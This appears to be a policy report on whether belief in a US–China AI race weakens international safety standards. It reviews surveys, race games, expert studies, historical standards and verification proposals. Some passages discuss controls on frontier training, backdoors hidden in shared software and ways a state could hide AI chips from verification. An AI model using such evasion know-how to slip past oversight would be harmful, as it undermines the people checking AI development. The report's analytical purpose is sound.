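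In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said in November that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. It can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

OpenAI appears to have stayed near the front despite the pauses. On 17 November Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had set a record earlier that month. The pauses may still have set OpenAI back, since nobody knows what it would have released without them. But it paused without a law requiring it to or a promise from its rivals to do the same, which is good evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice.

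OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence about governments. OpenAI stopped for days, after something had gone wrong, and the repairs were in its own interest. A government that accepted a demanding standard might have to delay models for months because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared. It would also worry about how a rival's army could use the delay.

### Testing the effect of race language

The best way to test the causal claim would be to tell a random half of a group of officials that their country was in a race, then ask the whole group about a shared safety rule. Nobody appears to have done this. Most of the available experiments involve ordinary citizens, and few vary whether the situation is described as a race.

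The closest evidence is a 2018 survey experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The researchers told some Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning and that the United States should invest to stay ahead. They told others that the race was beginning and could end in catastrophic accidents. The first message did little to change people's views, while the second lowered support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27 percent. People may therefore respond more to warnings about the dangers of a race than to news that one exists. But reading one short message is different from hearing years of speeches, and many respondents may already have believed in the race.

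A Gallup poll found a larger effect in the other direction. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent of 3,128 American adults supported developing AI weapons, and that support rose to 53 percent if another country was building them. But Gallup asked about weapons a rival was actually building, and people can support matching those without opposing a safety rule.

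Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China on economic cooperation as power shifts between the two countries. The results supported the idea that people in the declining country are more critical of cooperation because they worry about unequal gains. This fits Grieco's theory, but the experiments concerned trade rather than AI safety standards.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary AI rules with randomly varied features. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that favoured innovation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This pattern is consistent with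 a race making people wary of shared rules, but the researchers did not vary how they described the competition, and China and the United States are unusual in many other ways.

Many Americans seem to want both US leadership in AI and stricter rules for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also found that public opinion broadly matched the White House's view of a race. Yet in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026),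 in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll funded by an artists' rights campaign.

If the belief in a race weakens support for safety rules, it probably does so more among officials and companies than among voters. A minister may be blamed for losing the race, a risk voters don't take when they favor caution in a survey.

### Games, experts and official texts

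Laboratory games can show how people behave in a race, but not how they behave when they only believe they are in one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

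The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that for a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were ahead were often more careful, but that result was fragile and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

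People therefore seem to copy a rival's recklessness, which fits the last step in the chain from an economic lead to the refusal of a safety rule. But every pair in the experiment was in a real race, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing in a race from the effect of the competition itself. The players also risked only their own winnings. An AI catastrophe would hurt both sides, which might make real governments more careful.

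The game *Intelligence Rising* is closer to international politics, with players representing governments and companies trying to develop transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on the experience of three people who had run 43 games. These facilitators recalled companies that stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally, and blocs that formed along national lines. Losing sides often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, usually needed pressure from governments, and often involved deception. Yet games with good endings almost always included cooperation between competitors.

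The game's findings are useful warnings about what may go wrong, but they are poor evidence that belief in a race causes the loss of cooperation. The designers built the game around a race, so no comparison group played without one. The findings also rely on the organisers' memories.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study in which participants see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They put that chance at 10 percent or less with practical safeguards in place.

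This shows that many experts take the danger seriously and think governments and companies can reduce it. It doesn't test the causal claim, because the definition the experts received already said that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The definition covered companies as well as states.

Studies of texts have a similar problem, because they can show how officials describe the contest but not what those officials would have done if they had described it differently. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews earlier research and concludes that Cold War language about AI comes largely from treating the technology as a security matter. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) examines official and company documents from both countries for subjects on which the two might cooperate. Perry World House contrasts Xi's call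 to "win advantages" in AI with talk of winning or losing a war.

News coverage doesn't follow a simple pattern either. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to identify the moral of 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles urged caution more often and stressed innovation and collaboration less. Most of the difference arose because North American news was gloomier in general. The Chinese articles were in English, so they may differ from what people in China read.

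### What else could explain it

Companies had reasons to oppose safety rules before anyone worried about Chinese superintelligence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on Facebook could help Chinese competitors. Transformer describes how companies later used the same argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the reason he gave was that it targeted the largest models whether or not people used them for risky purposes.

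Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that the United States would stay ahead, while Nvidia wanted looser ones so that the world would depend on American chips. Since the same belief can support both positions, something else must explain the difference, and commercial interest is an obvious candidate. But lobbyists mention China because they expect officials to care. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Belief in a race may therefore account for much of lobbying's influence, even if it doesn't motivate the lobbyists.

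A comparison of two American administrations suggests that the belief isn't enough by itself.

| | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| **View of China** | A rival that must not reach AGI first | A rival for global dominance in AI |
| **Advanced chips** | Tightened controls | Sold some for a fee, restricted others |
| **Required safety reports from developers** | Introduced them | Revoked them |
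| **International safety work** | Helped build the Seoul network and planned thresholds | Rejected global governance; agreed to an incident channel with China |

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general American concern about AI misuse turned into concern about China in 2021 and 2022, shortly before the first chip controls. Belief in a race therefore probably helped cause those controls. Yet the same administration then introduced safety rules and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China. Many of its advisers thought that AGI was near, which made both the prize and the danger look large. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, so they had less reason to fear losing control of it. Doubt about the risks may thus explain the change in policy better than belief in a race does.

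Ideology probably mattered too. The Trump administration objected to European rules as well as Chinese influence, and it disliked global bodies in general. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve made a similar complaint about international bank rules, where nobody feared that one country would dominate the world. A government with these views could resist outside rules on AI even if it didn't believe it was in a race.

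The American record meets only part of the test set out in the first section. Officials named China when they attacked state AI laws. But the people who ended the reporting rule had always opposed it, and they resisted international rules in other fields too. On this evidence, belief in a race strengthened existing opposition to rules and made it easier to defend, but probably didn't create it.

Distrust between the United States and China has sources other than the race, such as Taiwan and tariffs, and China might have been just as wary of AI talks if nobody had mentioned a race. But the race has caused some of the distrust. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of safety institutes left Chinese institutions out. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that American experts think export controls have made it harder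 to work with China on AI rules.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that joint research on AI governance grew while official cooperation stalled. In March 2026, members of the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. Researchers don't have to decide whether to slow their country's AI development, which may be why the rivalry affected them less.

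The belief may do more damage by weakening people in the rival country who want safety rules. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that race language risks deepening mistrust between the two countries just when they most need to cooperate. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

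## What kept standards alive, and which AI standards meet those conditions

Rivals have kept some safety rules alive for decades, so the people arguing for guardrails in Beijing and Washington have precedents to learn from. The table rates seven cases on seven conditions that may have helped rules last. The chip case is the 1999 limit on emissions, because nobody proposed a safety rule during the trade dispute itself. The AI summit case is the set of risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, and the case for the United States and China is the incident channel.

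| Condition | Radio | Nuclear exports | Chips | Medicines | Bank capital | AI summits | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure harms both sides** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **The rule leaves the commercial lead alone** | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Others can detect a breach** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Firms gain from a single rule** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
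| **A large market can punish outsiders** | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes in 1987, but unused since 2024 | No | No |
| **An accident or crisis has made the risk plain** | Yes, but after the first agreement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not until 2026 | Yes |
| **A technical body meets routinely** | Partly | Not from 1977 to 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, without China | Not yet |
| **What happened to the rule** | Grew stricter until the war | Stalled, then tightened | Beat its target | Still in use | Lasted, but weaker since 2024 | Dropped | Too new to judge |

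Failure would harm both sides in almost every case, including those where cooperation weakened, so shared danger alone isn't enough to sustain cooperation. It may still affect which work survives, as Perry World House notes that official work on AI standards has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), where people recognise that failure could be catastrophic.

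The clearest difference between the rules that held up and those that did not is whether they threatened a commercial lead. Rules on nuclear exports, bank capital and frontier AI all threatened one, and all three stalled or weakened at some point. The medicines and emissions rules left competitors in roughly the same position relative to one another, and both held up. The radio convention falls in between because it broke Marconi's hold on customers but barely affected the navies.

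Regular meetings also seem to help. The nuclear suppliers agreed on controls for dual-use goods only after they started meeting again in 1991. Accidents and other shocks are a less consistent condition. A nuclear test prompted the rules on nuclear exports, and a debt crisis prompted those on bank capital. But Britain and Germany agreed to answer distress calls six years before the *Titanic* sank, and chip makers cut their emissions without any disaster.

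The Basel accord on bank capital fits the pattern badly. It lasted for decades even though it affected who won business, which counts against the idea that a standard must leave competition unaffected to survive. Governments later began to weaken it, even though breaches were still easy to see and the Basel Committee was still meeting. Those conditions didn't make up for the fact that the government of the largest market had lost interest in enforcing the rule.

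The seven cases in the table can't prove that any of these conditions caused a rule to survive, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. Rivals reached some agreement in most of the cases, so it would be easy to miss whatever stops rivals from agreeing at all. Anyone who rates the cases also knows how they ended, and may be tempted to find the conditions that fit the outcome.

The failure of the Baruch Plan, which is not in the table, gives the pattern some support. The plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Both superpowers had reason to fear a nuclear arms race, but Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Their work is one of 43 that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance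 Research*, all of which draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Other works in the review also blame secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty, so this case doesn't isolate a single cause either.

### What rivals can share safely

A safety rule between rivals usually requires them to exchange something, and the exchange carries risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up with the leader, or expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. A hostile partner might also use it for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

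They then judged four kinds of joint work against these risks. Verification research and writing shared protocols seemed easier, while shared infrastructure and joint evaluations seemed harder. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, and a protocol mostly records what everyone already knows. An evaluation can reveal more, because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, and their methods can also make the model more useful. For instance, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Drug regulators could pool their animal-test records because patents protected the drugs, but a developer has no such protection for a prompting technique like this.

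Even verification has risks. Inspectors in a data centre may learn what security systems it uses, and a government that helps to design a monitoring device could build in a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Their ratings are expert judgements about joint research more than about binding rules, and a protocol that researchers can easily write together may still be hard for governments to follow.

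Nuclear history shows that safety technology gets harder to share as it becomes more complex. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *Keep your enemies safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) examines this case and other American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, including some failures. Both superpowers wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

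According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that sharing a safety technology depends on how complex it is and how much the two sides trust each other. Engineers can explain a simple lock in a conversation, but passing on a complex safety system takes close technical cooperation, in which each side risks exposing sensitive information. Sharing is therefore likely to fail when the technology is complex and trust is low.

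A laboratory can easily tell a rival that it trains its models without internet access, but explaining how it monitors its AI agents may require telling the rival how the agents work.

### Checking an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking whether declared computing did what the party said it did and checking whether anyone is using large amounts of computing without declaring it.

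One proposal sets out six largely independent ways to check whether a state is complying, so that a state would have to defeat several of them to cheat. Security features inside AI chips could record what each chip did. Devices outside the chips could intercept the data passing between them, or measure their power use and compare it with the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

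The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme can fail if only a few loyal employees know about a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

Inspectors could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The strictest form of auditing, which would include short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware, isn't yet feasible.

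*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce within about a year to establish where chips are, who uses them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for American export controls but think the same checks could also help monitor future international agreements. China may be reluctant to accept a system that began as a way to enforce restrictions on it.

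### Five AI standards

The next table applies the same conditions to five possible standards, assuming that the United States and China both take part.

| Condition | Incident notification | Human control of weapons decisions | Safeguards against biological misuse | Testing before release | Shared limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure harms both sides** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if loss of control is a real danger |
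| **The rule leaves the lead alone** | Yes | Only for nuclear weapons | Mostly | Partly | No |
| **Others can detect a breach** | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Only at large sites |
| **Firms gain from a single rule** | No | No | Partly | Yes, if every market accepts the same tests | Partly |
| **A large market can punish outsiders** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **An accident has made the risk plain** | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
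| **A technical body meets routinely** | Not yet | No | Partly, without China | Partly, without China | No |

Both of the plain "yes" ratings on market power are due to the European Union, which can restrict sales of general-purpose models. It has no similar power over armies or over what governments tell each other.

### Accidents and weapons

Governments could limit the first notification of an incident to what escaped, what it reached and whether it is still active, which would reveal little beyond the accident itself. Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition of an AI incident could be a foundation for notification, but the two governments have yet to publish one.

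Nobody can verify that a government has reported every incident. But an incident that reaches another country may leave traces in that country's networks, and investigators there can compare those traces with any warning they received, or see that they received none. An accident that stays inside a laboratory leaves no traces for them to find. An agreement might therefore begin with incidents that cross a border, because a government that fails to report one runs some risk of being found out.

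Suspicion could still undermine the arrangement. *MAD problem*, an article on Chinese views of AI cooperation, reports that some people in China see sharing safety data as a ruse to take the country's technical secrets. It also cites Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. These fears are a good reason to keep early warnings short and give both sides the same duties.

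Governments agreeing on human control of weapons decisions would exchange a promise and perhaps a description of who has to approve what. This would reveal almost nothing, but it would also leave the other side with little to check. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that Bessent said the understanding he described in November had "nothing to do with competition". His claim is plausible for nuclear weapons.

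For other weapons it is doubtful. A drone that picks its own target can react faster than one that waits for an officer, and it can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. A government that kept the promise might lose a battle to one that broke it.

Inspecting the software would show a rival how the weapons work. Governments could instead invite observers to exercises, or keep records for investigators to examine after an incident, though neither would prove what a weapon might do in wartime. The Open Skies Treaty is a modest precedent for limited inspection. Its members let each other fly over their territory with agreed sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others could see. The United States and Russia have since left it.

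### Biological misuse and tests before release

Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with biological weapons, a subject on which their interests overlap. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus endangers every country, and a company loses few customers by refusing that help. Governments could share a list of tasks that models must refuse and the protections they expect, and each developer could report whether its model meets these requirements.

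The test questions would have to stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations of biological and similar dangers can involve sensitive national security information. A precise way of scoring a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to build a model with that ability.

A rival can check the safeguards on a model that anyone can use online by asking it for forbidden help. This check is less useful for downloadable models, because users can retrain them to remove their refusals. An effective rule might have to limit what such a model knows or whether a developer may release it. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so even this narrow rule could cause a dispute about relative gains. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, still thinks cooperation on the most dangerous risks is more likely than a sweeping agreement to slow AI.

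A general duty to test before release would go further. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers would test each frontier model for how much it increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and would have to address any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would need to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it released, had reported genuine results, and was not secretly running another model.

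Governments could exchange the testing method and a pass-or-fail result. A rival might still learn something from the timing, since a long unexplained delay would suggest that a model had failed. It would learn much more from the full scores or from the techniques testers used to bring out the model's full capabilities.

AI companies might gain from common tests, as drug companies did, if the US, the EU and China accepted the same results. But AI regulators have nothing like drug regulators' record of animal studies to show which test results predict a catastrophe. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, confirming that a model scored below a limit doesn't show that the limit keeps anyone safe.

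*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing in a model's initial training as a stand-in for danger, because AI safety is still too poorly understood for a better measure. A computing limit would be as clear as the 8 percent capital minimum for banks, but it could have the same weakness. Banks met the minimum while making riskier loans, and developers could stay under the limit while making smaller models more dangerous by improving their methods.

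### A limit on the pace of development

Apart from the rule on weapons, a shared limit on pace meets the fewest conditions of the five, and participants would have to give up much more. But some companies that would have to obey it support it. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also favoured coordinating to slow down.

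To make such a limit credible, governments would have to declare their AI chips, data centres and large training runs, which would give rivals a fairly complete picture of their programmes. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, such information usually made a close race more dangerous, although a limit both sides kept would also reduce the temptation to race.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked which checks would fail first if dangerous AI came to need less computing. They expect monitoring at declared sites to hold up, because inspectors in doubt can have the power cut off. Tracking new chips also looks feasible for now, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory.

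Finding hidden data centres is the weak point, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI has identified sites that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

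A government that secretly controlled 300,000 of those chips could divide them among a little over thirty sites, each just too small to find reliably by satellite. This may overstate the problem, because intelligence agencies would probably find more sites than Epoch AI, which looked for large ones it could confirm from public sources. Chips scattered across many buildings are also less useful for training one large model.

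Hidden sites would also weaken limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could review the algorithms that run on monitored chips. These reviews can't stop a developer from discovering and using better methods in a secret data centre.

The political problem is probably harder than the technical one. *MAD problem* reports that Bessent said in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." A government that believes this puts the winner's advantage close to its maximum. In the worked example, even a cautious rival may not persuade such a government to hold back. China might see a limit on pace as a way to freeze the American lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

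### Do easy agreements crowd out harder ones?

Incident notification meets more of the political conditions than a limit on the pace of AI development, partly because it requires much less of everyone involved. Critics could object that governments that can point to an incident channel will feel less pressure to agree on anything harder. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's record supports this objection, since the group took 14 years after publishing its first guidelines to add full-scope safeguards.

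Defenders of small agreements can reply that these give officials contacts, practice and some evidence of whether the other side keeps its word. The Associated Press reported that the September summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the working groups it made possible because these could stop problems from escalating. The radio case also supports this view, since Britain accepted the duty to answer distress calls in 1906 and then, in 1912, accepted the wider duty it had earlier refused.

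Routine contact between Chinese and American nuclear security experts has survived, but it didn't protect official work between the two countries. They jointly opened a training and research centre outside Beijing ten years ago. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, and Thorpe, writing for NTI, sees their talks as proof that there is "still plenty to agree on".

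A small agreement may be more likely to lead to a larger one if the parties schedule their next meeting. The radio delegates in Berlin agreed to meet again in London, while the nuclear suppliers set no schedule. For the incident channel, it would help if American and Chinese officials scheduled regular meetings and kept a harder subject, such as testing before release, on the agenda.
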